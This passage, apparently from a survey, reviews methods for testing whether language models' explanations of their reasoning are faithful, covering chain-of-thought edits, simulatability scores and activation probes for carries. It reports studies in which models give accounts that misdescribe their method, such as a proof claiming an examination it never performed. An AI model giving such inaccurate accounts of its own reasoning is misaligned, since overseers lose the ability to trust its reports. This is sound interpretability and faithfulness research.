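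*From Unconscious to Conscious Insights* (Siegler, 2006) describes how researchers used this difference. After each problem, the children said how they had solved it. If a child answered within four seconds and showed no sign of calculating, but claimed to have added and subtracted, the researchers counted an unreported use of the shortcut. Almost 90 percent of the children used the shortcut without reporting it before they first reported it. The average solution time was 12 seconds over the three problems before a child's first unreported use, and under 3 seconds on that first use. The four-second rule guarantees that the second average is low, but it doesn't explain why the same children took so much longer on the preceding problems.

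Siegler concludes that the children's discovery of the shortcut was unconscious at first. The times directly support only the narrower conclusion that the children's reports were wrong. Some children may have noticed the shortcut but still described the method they thought an adult wanted to hear about.

Adults' reports of their strategies can depend on what the experimenter tells them. *Telling stories* (Kirk and Ashcraft, 2001) studied this for simple arithmetic, and *Strategy Use and Basic Arithmetic Cognition in Adults* (Metcalfe, 2010) describes the result as showing that strategy reports are "very sensitive to instructional biases". Such reports can still be useful. *Third graders' verbal reports of multiplication strategy use* (Jolles, 2015) found that the reports of 106 Dutch children were largely consistent with known patterns of speed, accuracy and error.

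Metcalfe's experiments show how a supposedly objective test can go wrong. Earlier researchers had asked people to recognise numbers they had just added or compared. With large numbers, people were slower after adding than after comparing, apparently because a method with several steps had interfered with their memory. In Metcalfe's version the delay was 390 milliseconds. But people were also 162 milliseconds slower at saying whether a number was odd or even, which didn't require remembering the sum, so part of the delay came from switching tasks after a hard problem. Tests that rely on a language model's errors need the same kind of control, because a harder sum may produce more errors under any method.

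### Probabilities in place of times

Since every forward pass has the same length, solution times can't expose a shortcut behind a model's one-word answer. The nearest substitute is the probability the model assigns to each possible next token. For the two sums that begin with 147, a tester can compare the probabilities of the two candidate first digits:

$$m=\log\frac{P(4)}{P(3)}$$

If the model uses one-digit lookahead, *m* should be about the same for 147 + 251 and 147 + 255. If it carries, *m* should be well below zero for the first sum and well above zero for the second. This pattern may be visible in *m* even if the model answers both correctly, since the output looks the same whether the first digit had a probability of 55 percent or 99.9 percent. Zhong and colleagues used scores in a similar way to distinguish small networks that did modular addition.

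A low probability shows only that the digit was hard for the model to predict. Unfamiliar numbers could have the same effect, so the test still needs comparison problems such as 149 + 249. Models that reason in writing before they answer write more on some problems than on others. The length of that text is a closer parallel to solution time, but it gives little information about what happened within each pass.

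### Does the explanation help someone predict the model?

A tester who has no specific alternative method in mind can use a more general test, in which an observer reads the model's explanation and tries to predict its answers to related questions. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, applied this test to 18 models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. They reason that reading a faithful explanation should improve the observer's predictions.

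The researchers turned seven existing datasets into yes-or-no questions. The questions from one dataset were about whether a patient had heart disease, given details such as age, cholesterol and type of chest pain, and those from another were moral dilemmas about a car that must hit one of two groups. For each question, a model gave an answer and an explanation. The researchers then picked a related case from the same dataset that differed in at most two features. A second model, the predictor, saw the original question and answer and predicted what the first model would say about the related case, once without the explanation and once with it.

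Mayne and colleagues used five predictors and 7,000 pairs of cases. They measured how much of the possible improvement the explanations delivered:

$$\mathrm{NSG}=\frac{A_{\text{with}}-A_{\text{without}}}{1-A_{\text{without}}}$$

Here *A* is the predictors' accuracy, and NSG stands for normalised simulatability gain. If the explanations raise accuracy from 80 to 86 percent, they remove 6 of the 20 points of error, so NSG is 30 percent. A score of 100 percent means the explanations made prediction perfect, and a negative score means they misled the predictors.

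Every model's explanations helped the predictors guess its answers to related cases. NSG ranged from 11 to 37 percent, and accuracy rose by between 3.8 and 10.8 percentage points. In roughly 5 to 15 percent of cases, though, all five predictors got the related case wrong after reading the explanation. For example, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue into four men rather than swerve and kill four women, and said it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

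This is useful evidence about the reasons models give. If a model says that age decided its diagnosis, changing the age is a fair test of the claim. But an explanation can help predict a model's answers even when it comes from someone who has no access to how the model works. Mayne and colleagues checked for this by replacing each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. Across the five families compared, the models' own explanations scored between 30.2 and 35.9 percent, and the substitutes scored between 28.0 and 33.2 percent.

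The models' own explanations did better than the substitutes in every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves, and it may well be. But the substitutes achieved about nine-tenths of the gain without that knowledge, so most of an explanation's predictive value evidently comes from saying what a sensible answerer would consider, given the question and the answer.

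### Why a false report of carrying can score well

Suppose a predictor that adds poorly has to predict Haiku's answers to new two-digit sums, and is right 60 percent of the time without help. It then reads Haiku's account of carrying, follows the steps and gets every sum right. If Haiku gets them right too, the predictor's accuracy and NSG are both 100 percent. On Mayne and colleagues' scale, the account would count as perfectly faithful, although Haiku may not have carried at all.

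A true report about an estimate and a last digit could not score higher than a report of carrying, and it might well score lower, because carrying is easier for a weak predictor to follow. A predictor that already adds well would predict every answer without any report, so NSG would be zero divided by zero. In both cases, the score depends only on the answers that the described method yields, not on which method Haiku used. Mayne and colleagues treat the causal faithfulness of explanations as separate from what they measure.

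Inputs on which the two procedures fail differently would improve the test, but only if the scoring changed. A predictor given an accurate report of Mistral's limited lookahead would expect it to often get sums wrong when the tens digits add up to 9. But Mistral still gets the hundreds digit right on more than 70 percent of these sums, so the best single prediction is still the correct answer. A predictor that believed Mistral carried would make the same prediction, so both reports would earn the same accuracy. To reward the better report, the tester would have to ask the predictors for the probability of each answer. For 256 + 142, the predictor with the accurate report might put 75 percent on 398 and the other 99 percent. A few hundred such sums would show which was closer to how often Mistral is right.

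### Method switches, slips and full equivalence

Inputs on which the two methods would fail differently are often unusual, and a model may use a different method on them than on ordinary inputs. Testing Haiku on twenty-digit sums would show how it adds twenty-digit numbers, which may not be how it added 36 and 59. Siegler's account shows that even the mix of problems can change the method. Children who had whole sessions of *A* + *B* − *B* problems used the shortcut earlier and more often than children who got them mixed with other problems. They were also more likely to use it where it didn't work, as in *A* + *B* + *B*.

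The safest inputs are therefore those closest to the original question. The pair 147 + 251 and 147 + 255 is good in this respect because neither sum looks special. Llama-3's results are harder to extend because it made the errors that indicate its method on six-digit sums but not on the hard three-digit ones.

A model may also give a wrong answer because it made a mistake while following the procedure it reports. In *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models a list of simple arithmetic steps and asked for the final value. On average, the models' first answers were right 63 percent of the time for lists of 5 steps and 20 percent for lists of 95. Some of the written working contained fewer steps than the list did. The models often failed even though they were given an explicit method, so a single error is poor evidence that a model used a different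 method.

The tester can predict the pattern of errors that slips in a procedure would produce. If a model adds by carrying but sometimes loses a carry, its errors should become more common as the number of carries grows, and the affected digit should usually be too low by 1. Errors on sums without any carry need another explanation. The tester should therefore compare the rival procedure with a version of the claimed one that makes mistakes, since any error would refute a flawless version. That version should limit which slips can occur and where, because one that allows any slip anywhere fits every result.

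This kind of test can't distinguish two methods that give the same answers and fail on the same inputs. If the model never makes a mistake on the sums in question, the tester has very little to compare apart from differences in the probabilities it assigns to answers. The tester then has to look inside the model or, if the model wrote its steps before answering, edit those steps.

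## Editing the written steps to see whether the answer depends on them

If a model writes its steps before it answers, a tester can change one of them and have the model continue from there. Suppose a model adding 36 and 59 writes that 6 and 9 make 15, so the last digit is 5 and the carry is 1. The tester changes the 1 to a 0, deletes everything after it, and has the model continue. If the model uses the written carry, it should find 8 tens and answer 85. If it still answers 95, its answer after the edit didn't depend on the written carry, though its original answer might have.

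### Four kinds of edit

Lanham, Chen and colleagues introduced the standard set of edits in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). They sampled 100 chains of thought from an assistant model with 175 billion parameters for each question in eight multiple-choice sets.

The simplest edit is to cut the text off after some sentence and make the model answer at once. This *forced early answer* should often differ from the answer after the full text if the model uses the missing steps, and should match it otherwise. The chain of thought changed the answer more than 60 percent of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10 percent of the time on three sets of school science questions. A model can also use the steps without benefiting much from them. On a set of logic questions, the written reasoning improved accuracy by only 1 point, yet the answers depended on it more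 than in any other set except algebra.

Another test is to put a mistake into one sentence and have the model write the rest again. The mistake should change the answer only if the model uses that step. In one example, the model had to find 24 percent of 30 percent, which is 7.2 percent. After the researchers changed the 24 to 20, the model calculated 6 percent, which wasn't among the choices, and picked 4.67 percent. The eight sets of questions ranked in almost the same order as they had when the model was forced to answer early.

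Replacing all the written steps with dots tests whether the words improve the model's accuracy or whether the extra forward passes for a longer text are enough. If the passes are enough, a row of dots should raise accuracy too. Lanham and colleagues found no gain from any number of dots, and accuracy on some questions fell slightly, perhaps because long rows of dots are unfamiliar input. Zaman and Srivastava use a single "..." for this test because they had found that filler without repetition gives more reliable measurements.

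Rewording the steps keeps their meaning, so a model that uses that meaning should answer as before, while one that relies on information hidden in the choice of words should do worse. Lanham and colleagues found similar accuracy after rewording. A model that ignores the steps would also answer as before, so this test is informative only if another edit has shown that the answer depends on them.

On most of the tasks, larger models depended less on their written reasoning. Models also depended on it less when the additions were easier. That makes 36 + 59 a poor problem to test with these edits. Haiku answered 95 without writing any steps, so it would probably also have answered 95 if it had written steps and been forced to answer before the first one.

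### Deleting one step at a time

*How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) points out that cutting the text short tests whether the steps before the cut are enough to reach the answer, while deleting a single step tests whether that step is necessary.

In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) deleted single steps from the written reasoning of 16 models, and also showed the models each step on its own. On school maths problems, deleting a step changed the answer of OpenAI's o4-mini 87.5 percent of the time, and the model reached its original answer from a single step only 1.7 percent of the time. For GPT-5.4, deleting a step changed the answer 8.8 percent of the time, and a single step was enough to reach the original answer 80.3 percent of the time. Written reasoning raised Kimi-K2.5's accuracy on these problems by 94 points, but deleting any one step changed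 its answer only about 1 percent of the time.

Kimi evidently needed the text, so a low score for single steps can't mean that the text is useless. Written solutions repeat themselves, and if a number appears in two sentences, deleting one sentence leaves the number in the other. Basu and Chakraborty reply that repetition can't explain the lowest scores, such as when GPT-5.4 judged whether film reviews were positive and only 0.1 percent of deletions changed its answer. They say a score that low would take at least 1,000 independent routes to the answer, but two are enough to bring it down to zero, because if each is sufficient, breaking one never changes the answer.

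*Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) uses an edit that works better when the written steps repeat information. It slightly changes the numbers in a step, both with the surrounding text intact and with that text disturbed. A step may seem to have no effect on the answer while another sentence supports it, but have an effect once that sentence is disturbed.

### When the model settles on its answer

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, followed the answer through the whole text in two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They used MMLU-Redux, a set of exam questions that mostly test recall, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions that take several steps of reasoning. At successive points in the text, they tried to predict the model's final answer in three ways:

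- They cut the text off and forced the model to answer.
- They applied a probe that they had trained to read the final answer from the activations.
- They showed the text so far to another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which named the answer the text had reached or said that it hadn't reached one.

If a model works out its answer in the text, all three predictions should improve together. If it already has the answer, the forced answers and the probe should be right well before the text contains any clue to the answer.

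On the recall questions, forced answers and probes did well from the beginning, while the text monitor caught up later. On the hard questions, all three started near chance and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues summarised this by how much the rate of improvement differed between the monitor and each of the other two methods. A value near zero means that further text helped both about equally:

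| Model and questions | Probe against monitor | Forced answer against monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, recall | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, hard | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, recall | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, hard | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The difference is very large for DeepSeek-R1 and much smaller for GPT-OSS, which seems to have reached its answer before its text showed it on some hard questions too.

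Questions within a set also differed in whether the probe's prediction changed during the written steps. Asked what the term "New World Order" meant, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through the four options three times, but the probe had assigned one option a probability of more than 90 percent since the first step. On a question about Python, the probe's initial prediction was an answer that was right for an older version. The written steps began to discuss the version in the question at step 38, and the probe's prediction changed at around the same time.

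Reasoning models often write that they are reconsidering or have just realised something. In DeepSeek-R1's answers to the recall questions, such turns were less than half as common where the probe had been at least 90 percent confident throughout. Boppana and colleagues take this as a sign that the turns reflect real uncertainty. But *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) found many passages of self-checking after the point where the text was already sufficient for the final answer. Corrupting the text after that point did far less damage than corrupting the text before it. These checks may still have been genuine, since a genuine check that finds no mistake also leaves the answer unchanged.

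A model that can answer early may still describe its method accurately. It could compute 95 by carrying digits before writing any steps, and then write out those same steps. Lanham and colleagues also note that reasoning written after the conclusion may be faithful. A forced early answer can show that the model didn't need the text, but showing that the text misdescribes the method requires other evidence.

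Basu and Chakraborty looked for the layer at which a model's answer is settled within a single forward pass. They used the logit lens, which translates the activations at each layer into the token the model would produce if it stopped there. In a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, the leading token stopped changing at layer 7 of 28. The activations at the written steps became most similar to those at the answer only at layer 26. Basu and Chakraborty conclude that the written reasoning comes after the model has determined its answer.

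This is weak evidence, partly because the sample is only 15 problems. Similar activations also don't show that information moved from one place to the other. And the pass that produces the answer begins after the model has finished writing the steps, so even its first seven layers can draw on them. An answer that settles early in that pass may still have come from the written steps.

### Edits with only one correct consequence

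An answer that merely changes after an edit could mean that the edit confused the model. Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Chain*, therefore chose tasks in which a fixed rule turns the written steps into the answer, so that each edit implies a particular new answer. They used four kinds of intermediate structure:

| Task | What the model writes first | What follows from it |
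|---|---|---|
| Grading a chemistry answer | A checklist of true or false items | The number of true items is the grade |
| Checking a factual claim | Yes-or-no answers to smaller questions | The claim is supported or refuted |
| Checking a claim about a table | A formal query | The query comes out true or false |
| Predicting what a program returns | The value of each variable, line by line | The returned value |

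One test program adds 1 to a number and doubles the result. For an input of 3, the model wrote that *y* was 4 and that the program returned 8. If the tester changes the written 4 to a 7, a model that follows its own trace should answer 14, which it would otherwise have no reason to say. In the chemistry task, Qwen-3 8B gave a student 7 points. After the researchers changed one item on its checklist from true to false, it gave the student 6.

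Somov and colleagues compared two scores. Let *C* be the rule, *m* the structure the model wrote and *y* its answer, with a star for the versions after the edit:

$$F_{\text{ID}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mathbf{1}\big[C(m_i)=y_i\big]$$

$$F_{\text{Strong}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mathbf{1}\big[C(m_i)=y_i\ \text{and}\ C(m_i^*)=y_i^*\big]$$

The first score is the share of cases in which the answer agrees with the model's own steps. The second, the strong score, also requires the new answer to agree with the edited steps. Across twelve models, the strong score was about 18 to 23 points lower than the first on three of the four tasks. The largest model, Qwen3-235B, had the largest gap on programs. Its answers agreed with its own steps 74 percent of the time, more than any other model's, but its strong score was only 16 percent.

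A *counterfactual* edit puts an error into a correct structure, and a *correction* repairs a structure that the model got wrong. Most models followed counterfactual edits more often than corrections, and Somov and colleagues conclude that it is easier to disrupt an answer than to repair one. But the comparison isn't quite fair, because corrections apply only to problems where the model had already got the structure wrong, and those are probably harder. A better test would damage a correct structure and then repair it, so that both edits are made on the same problem.

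A model might also read the edited checklist but miscount. To distinguish such errors from ignoring the steps, Somov and colleagues gave eight of the models a tool that applied the rule. The model only had to pass its structure to the tool, whose result counted as the answer. The gap between the two scores then fell below 3 points in most cases. On the chemistry task, it stayed at 26 points for Gemma-2 2B and 18 for Falcon-3 3B, which had trouble writing the request to the tool.

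Somov and colleagues infer that much of the original gap came from difficulty with the final calculation. For programs, they conclude instead that the more capable models ignored the trace and ran the program themselves. The models may have ignored the checklist for factual claims too, since they judged 82 percent of those correctly without one. Either way, the tool changes what the test measures, because a model can copy an edited trace into a request even if it would have ignored that trace when answering by itself. The tool is still useful for someone building a grading system, because it makes the grade depend on the checklist.

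### Shortcuts that the text doesn't admit

Sometimes a false account is visible without any editing. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for unjustified leaps in correct solutions to problems from the Putnam, a very hard mathematics competition for undergraduates. One problem asks for which positive whole numbers *n* the equation

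$$2a^n+3b^n=4c^n$$

has a solution in positive whole numbers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet correctly answered that only *n* = 1 works. For the larger values, it tried one set of numbers with *n* = 2, found that it failed, and then said that a careful examination of the constraints had ruled out everything else. The text contains no such examination. In a separate conversation, the same model judged that step obviously invalid.

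Arcuschin and colleagues kept only correct answers that were hard to guess, and had a model pick out the steps each written argument depended on. Another model then judged those steps with eight yes-or-no questions, and the researchers reviewed the flagged solutions by hand. They repeated the search on the 2024 exam, which appeared after the models' training data ended, to check that the models weren't remembering published answers, and confirmed 14 of 17 flagged cases. When models retried problems they had solved with a confirmed shortcut, 65 percent of the new solutions also contained one, against a baseline of 18.8 percent. Models trained to reason at length took fewer shortcuts than their ordinary counterparts from the same three developers.

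The method involves choosing steps by their role in the written argument, which may not be their role in producing the answer. Claude may have done some relevant work without writing it down, or guessed. Forcing Claude to answer just before it makes the claim about the constraints would at least show whether it had already settled on *n* = 1.

### Recomputing from the question

A model that can answer from the question alone can recover the right answer after almost any edit to its written steps. It may still have used a step until the tester made that step contradict the question. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, therefore recommends first measuring accuracy with the question alone. If adding the steps doesn't clearly raise accuracy, an unchanged answer is weak evidence about whether the model normally uses them.

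By this standard, a tester would learn very little about Haiku by editing its steps for 36 + 59. A sum too long to do without writing would be a better test, although the model might use a different method for it. Telling the model to trust the edited text is less reliable. When Somov and colleagues gave Qwen-3 8B their strongest instruction to do so, its strong score rose from 52 to 63 percent on the chemistry task but fell from 31 to 21 percent on factual claims.

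### Copying the edited number

A changed answer can also mislead, because a model may copy a number that it wouldn't otherwise have used. Many worked solutions end with a line such as "The answer is 24". When Garcia corrupted the last third of such solutions to school maths problems, the accuracy of the small model Qwen 2.5-3B fell by 76 points. When Garcia removed the answer line first, corrupting the last third lowered accuracy by only 4 points. Without that comparison, a tester would have concluded that the important calculations came near the end.

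Garcia also gave models correct working that ended in a wrong answer line. Models with three to seven billion parameters followed the wrong line 63 to 100 percent of the time. Phi-4, with 14 billion, did so 30 percent of the time, and a Qwen model with 32 billion only 1 percent. But when Garcia examined models as they wrote solutions, fewer than 5 percent of the answers were determined early. A model may therefore calculate step by step while writing a solution and still copy the last line when given a finished one. A tester can guard against this copying by removing the answer line and comparing the effects of edits at several places in the text.

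### When the edit changes the mechanism

Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's CoT*, studied written addition in GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller reasoning model from OpenAI. The researchers, all at Brown University, put 256 three-digit sums into the same format. For 111 + 435, the central part reads:

$$111+400=511,\quad 511+30=541,\quad 541+5=546$$

If the researchers change the second 511 to 611, the next result should be 641. Over five such steps, the model followed the edited number 39.3 percent of the time on average. For this step it did so only 21.1 percent of the time, which suggests that its next result mostly doesn't depend on the written 511.

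But 511 appears twice, and changing only one makes the two copies inconsistent. When Kang and colleagues changed both to 611, the model wrote 641 every time, even though the edited text gave the sum of 111 and 400 as 611. The final sum also appears twice, at the end of the text. Changing only the last copy never changed the answer, but changing both did so 99.2 percent of the time. A tester who edits only one copy of a number may therefore badly underestimate how much the model uses it.

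Kang and colleagues then tested whether the model handles an edited text differently from an ordinary one. During unedited runs on twenty other sums, they recorded its attention patterns, which determine how much each position draws on the others. They imposed these patterns on runs in which they had changed only the second 511, and the model followed the edit 73.3 percent of the time. With patterns from other edited runs, it did so only 14.7 percent of the time, so the increase didn't come just from imposing a pattern. Apparently the model normally relies on the written number but uses other sources when the number looks wrong, which means the edit changed the mechanism that the researchers wanted to measure.

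They also let the model continue freely after an edit and sorted 60 of the results by hand. In 73.3 percent, the model pointed out the error and corrected it. In 3.3 percent, it carried the error through to a wrong answer. In another 10 percent, it added a step that led back to the right total, such as rewriting 252 + 175 as 252 + 500 − 325. In the remaining 13.3 percent, its working led to a wrong total, but it gave the right one anyway.

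These results are evidence against treating every unchanged answer as a sign of unused reasoning, as the mistake test of Lanham and colleagues does. A model ends with the original answer whether it ignores a wrong step or reads and corrects it. Kang and colleagues add that even an explicit correction may be a way of getting back to an answer the model already had. An answer that changes to exactly the value the edit implies is fairly good evidence that the written number can determine the answer, but an unchanged answer is much weaker evidence that the number normally doesn't.

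### What editing can't reach

None of these edits can test Haiku's explanation of how it added 36 and 59, because Haiku wrote about the carry only after answering. A tester could change the carry in the explanation and ask for the sum again, but Haiku would then compute the new answer with the altered explanation in its context. The result would show how that text affects the new answer, but not how Haiku reached the first 95. Having Haiku write its steps before answering would also test a new calculation, because Haiku could use the written steps.

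A model can use a step in its chain of thought and still do the arithmetic inside that step in a way the text doesn't describe. The edits by Kang and colleagues show that GPT-OSS-20B can use the written 511 to produce 541, but not how it adds the 30, because it writes no working in between. Similarly, if a model writes "6 and 9 make 15, carry 1" and later adds that 1 to the tens, the written carry is part of its method, but the 15 may have come from a memorised sum or from an estimate combined with a last digit. To find out which, a tester has to examine the activations that produced the 15.

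## Looking inside for the intermediate values the report implies

If Haiku added 36 and 59 the way it reported, it computed a ones sum of 15 and a carry of 1 before it wrote 95. A tester who can read the model's activations can look for those numbers. The usual tool is a *linear probe*, which predicts a value from weighted sums of the activations at one place in the model.

### How to train a probe for the carry

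Yan (2025), in *Addition in Four Movements*, searched for carries in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model with 32 layers. The procedure had four steps:

1. Collect activations. Yan gave the model sums in the form "Calculate: 347+285 =" and recorded the activations at the last token, from which the model predicts the start of its answer.
2. Label each sum with the value of interest, here 1 if a chosen column produces a carry and 0 if it doesn't. For each of the three columns, Yan used 1,000 three-digit sums, half of them with a carry.
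3. Fit a separate probe for each layer on 80 percent of the sums, leaving the model itself unchanged.
4. Test each probe on the other 20 percent and compare its accuracy with guessing.

A probe gives each possible value *k* a score and turns the scores into probabilities:

$$\mathbf{o}=W\mathbf{h}+\mathbf{b},\qquad \hat p_k=\frac{e^{o_k}}{\sum_j e^{o_j}}$$

Here **h** is the list of activations. Fitting adjusts *W* and **b** to minimise the average of −log *p̂* for the right value, which penalises the probe for giving that value a low probability.

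The chance level depends on which sums are tested. It was 50 percent in Yan's balanced sets. In random two-digit sums, 45 of the 100 pairs of ones digits produce a carry, so a probe that always predicted "no carry" would be right 55 percent of the time. For the ones sum, which can take 19 values, always predicting 9 would be right 10 percent of the time.

To test Haiku's report, a tester needs activations from the forward pass that produced 95. In later passes, the model is about to write that it carried the 1, so a carry might be readable there even if the model didn't use one to get 95.

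Yan's probes began to improve around layer 14 and were right almost every time by layer 19, for all three columns. We can't safely conclude from this that the model works out its carries in those layers. Nor could we have safely concluded that the model doesn't carry if the probes had stayed at 50 percent.

### A probe can work out the carry itself

Suppose the activations contain nothing but copies of the 6 and the 9. A linear probe can weight each digit by its value, add the two, and answer "carry" whenever the total is above 9.5. It will be right on every sum, although the model never computed a carry. The ones sum is no safer. If the probe gives each candidate *k* the score

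$$o_k=k(a_0+b_0)-\tfrac{1}{2}k^2$$

the highest score always goes to the true ones sum. A similar score finds the tens sum, because that depends only on which multiple of ten the total has reached.

The last digit of the sum is harder to get from copies of the input digits. If the two digits being added are random, neither one alone gives any clue to the last digit of their sum, so a linear probe fitted to separate copies of them does no better than guessing. But carrying and the two-path method both compute this value, so finding it doesn't help to distinguish them.

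A related problem is that a probe may learn its task from the labels without finding anything in the model. The standard check is to train a second, control probe on randomised labels and subtract its accuracy from the real probe's. The difference is called *selectivity*. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) tested a probe for the colour of an object, in a task with only about eight colours. The probe had the right colour among its top ten guesses 82.4 percent of the time, but the control probe scored 88.2 percent.

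A carry probe could easily pass this check by reading the digits rather than a carry the model had computed. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), probes for parity (whether a count is odd or even) clearly passed, with at least 99.97 percent accuracy, while control probes on shuffled labels stayed within 0.2 points of 50 percent. But shuffling breaks the link between the label and the input, so the control probes can't use copies of the input to predict their labels, while the real probes can. A more flexible probe makes this problem worse because, as *Excess Separability* (2026) notes, a sufficiently expressive probe can recover anything computable from the input.

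Trying the probe on a model that can't do the task can help. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked a small model whether an ant that followed a list of moves would end up at a given position. A probe's score was the chance that it ranked a random true case above a random false one, so 0.5 is guessing. On paths too long for the model to follow, the probe scored only 0.58, as one would hope. On short paths, which the model could partly follow, it scored 0.70.

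*Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) found the opposite on other tasks. In six Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, probes scored at least 0.99 from the earliest checkpoint tested, 1,000 steps into training. The largest model's own output scored as low as 0.524 on the same measure. When a probe can read a value almost perfectly from a model that can barely answer, the value is more likely to come from the question than from the model's reasoning.

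### A digit that is present but hard to read

A failed probe is also unreliable evidence. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (Merin, 2026) tested whether a probe could read the simplest kind of value, a digit copied from a number in a word problem, at the last token of the prompt. It used two ordinary models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and 7B, and two *looped* models, Ouro-1.4B and 2.6B, which run the same layers several times.

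An ordinary probe was right 12 to 27 percent of the time on kinds of problems it wasn't trained on, compared with 10 percent for guessing. Even with about 45,000 training questions, no probe given one prompt at a time was right more than 52 percent of the time.

The activations did encode the digit. Merin made ten copies of each question that differed only in that digit, so any two formed a *minimal pair*, and only the digit could have caused a difference between their activations. Merin then subtracted the average of the ten activations from each one, which removed everything they shared, and trained a probe on what remained. This probe was right 79 to 88 percent of the time on average in three of the models and 92 to 97 percent in Ouro-1.4B, again on kinds of question it hadn't seen.

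The ordinary probe failed because changing a digit moves the activations only slightly, while changing the question moves them much more along the same directions. In bare sums such as "What is 247 plus 580?", where only the numbers vary, an ordinary probe read the last digits of both numbers with 96 to 100 percent accuracy. A probe may therefore fail because the prompts vary too much. The minimal-pair probe can't always replace the ordinary one, because it needs all ten versions of a question and so shows only that a digit is present.

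Minimal pairs also showed that a probe's ability to read a value is weak evidence that the model uses it. Merin added an irrelevant sentence about a park with 43 red benches and varied either the number or the colour. At the position where the answer begins in Ouro-1.4B, the probe read the number with 96 to 100 percent accuracy and the colour with 99 to 100 percent. Yet changing the number hardly ever changed the first token of the answer.

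### Tests for copies, mixing and use

Merin built a series of tests to decide whether the model computed and used a readable value. The tests vary two or more inputs together and keep the rest of the problem fixed.

To test whether a probe could be computing a value from copies of the input digits, Merin trains the same probe on a clean record of those digits instead of the activations. This second probe's accuracy is the *copy ceiling*, which the probe on the activations has to beat. For the last digit of a bare sum, the ceiling was 10 percent, no better than guessing. For a carry, it would be 100 percent because a linear probe can compute the carry from the digits, so no carry probe could beat it.

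Beating the ceiling shows only that the model has combined the inputs somehow. A network that mixes *a* and *b* haphazardly can make *a* + *b* readable, but it will also make *a* − *b* readable. Merin therefore writes each problem in two versions, such as "gave her 13 more stickers" and "took 13 of her stickers". If the model is computing the step, the sum should be more readable from its activations in the first version, and the difference in the second.

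The first attempt at this test compared probe accuracies, and it failed on a case where the model was certainly computing the value. Just before the model wrote the result, even random functions of the two digits were readable at 99 to 100 percent, so accuracy had no room to favour the right one. The replacement first removes from the activations whatever the separate digits explain, and then measures how much of the remaining variation each combination accounts for. Let *D*₊ be the share for *a* + *b* minus the share for *a* − *b* in the addition version, and *D*₋ the reverse in the subtraction version. The statistic is

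$$I=\frac{D_++D_-}{2}$$

A general preference for sums raises *D*₊ and lowers *D*₋ by the same amount, so it cancels out. Passing requires both differences to be positive and *I* to be at least 0.30 of *N*, the average share of the combination that each version needs. Merin set that threshold using 420 sets of artificial activations, which contained copies and random mixtures but no computed step. The highest ratio of *I* to *N* among them was 0.19.

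This version would also work for carries, because removing the copies of the digits from the activations would leave information about the carry only if the model had computed it.

An interchange intervention tests whether the model uses the value by replacing only the part of the activations that encodes it with the corresponding part from a partner problem. The test requires first removing the directions that encode copied inputs. In one experiment, the replacement changed the result the model wrote in 30 percent of pairs when it included the copied digit, and in 2 percent when it didn't. A value counts as used if the replacement succeeds at least 10 percentage points more often than replacing a random part of the same size.

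### Readable in one place, used in another

Merin checked the test for use on a question with a hidden step. Qwen2.5-7B had to complete "The capital of the country where the city of X is located is" for 1,038 cities in 25 countries. The model never writes the country's name, but it has to identify the country if it answers in two steps.

At the last token of the city's name, replacing the country changed the answer to the other country's capital in 79 percent of pairs, while replacing a random part of the activations had no effect. So the model used the country there. At the last token of the prompt, a simple classifier identified the country with 92 to 100 percent accuracy from layer 12 onwards, but replacing the country never changed the answer. Replacing all the activations at that position didn't change it either, in any layer tested up to layer 20, so the model wasn't using the country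 at that position in those layers.

Someone who had probed only the last token would have correctly concluded that the model represents the country, but would have been wrong about where that representation matters. In other cases, the model may represent a value without using it anywhere. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists this among the basic limits of probing, along with probes that detect something merely correlated with their target. Xun also shifted the Pythia models' activations along the direction each probe had learned. In 43 of 48 combinations of model and checkpoint, this had no more effect than a shift in a random direction. Shifting activations along one direction at one place is a weak intervention, though, so this result mainly shows that a good direction for reading a value may be a poor one for changing it.

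Dalton found the same gap for carries. In Olmo-3-7B, probes read the carry into a column about equally well before and after the last stages of training. Pushing activations along the probes' directions didn't change the carry correctly, and two more elaborate interventions rarely or never produced the answer that a changed carry implies. Dalton doesn't rule out that the model uses a carry, since the interventions may have targeted the wrong place or assumed the wrong kind of carry. Merin counts a failed replacement as evidence only if a comparable one, at a similar distance and signal strength, has been shown to work.

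### Two cases the tests could not settle

Merin applied the tests to Ouro-1.4B on word problems. In one, Maya has 30 stickers, gets 30 more and uses 13. The answer is *a* + *b* − *c*, and the model gives it without writing *a* + *b*. Just before the last digit of the answer, the activations favoured *a* + *b* in the addition version and *a* − *b* in the subtraction version. The ratio of *I* to *N* was 0.63, well above the bar. When Merin allowed for carries and borrows, the ratio stayed above a bar recalculated for these problems.

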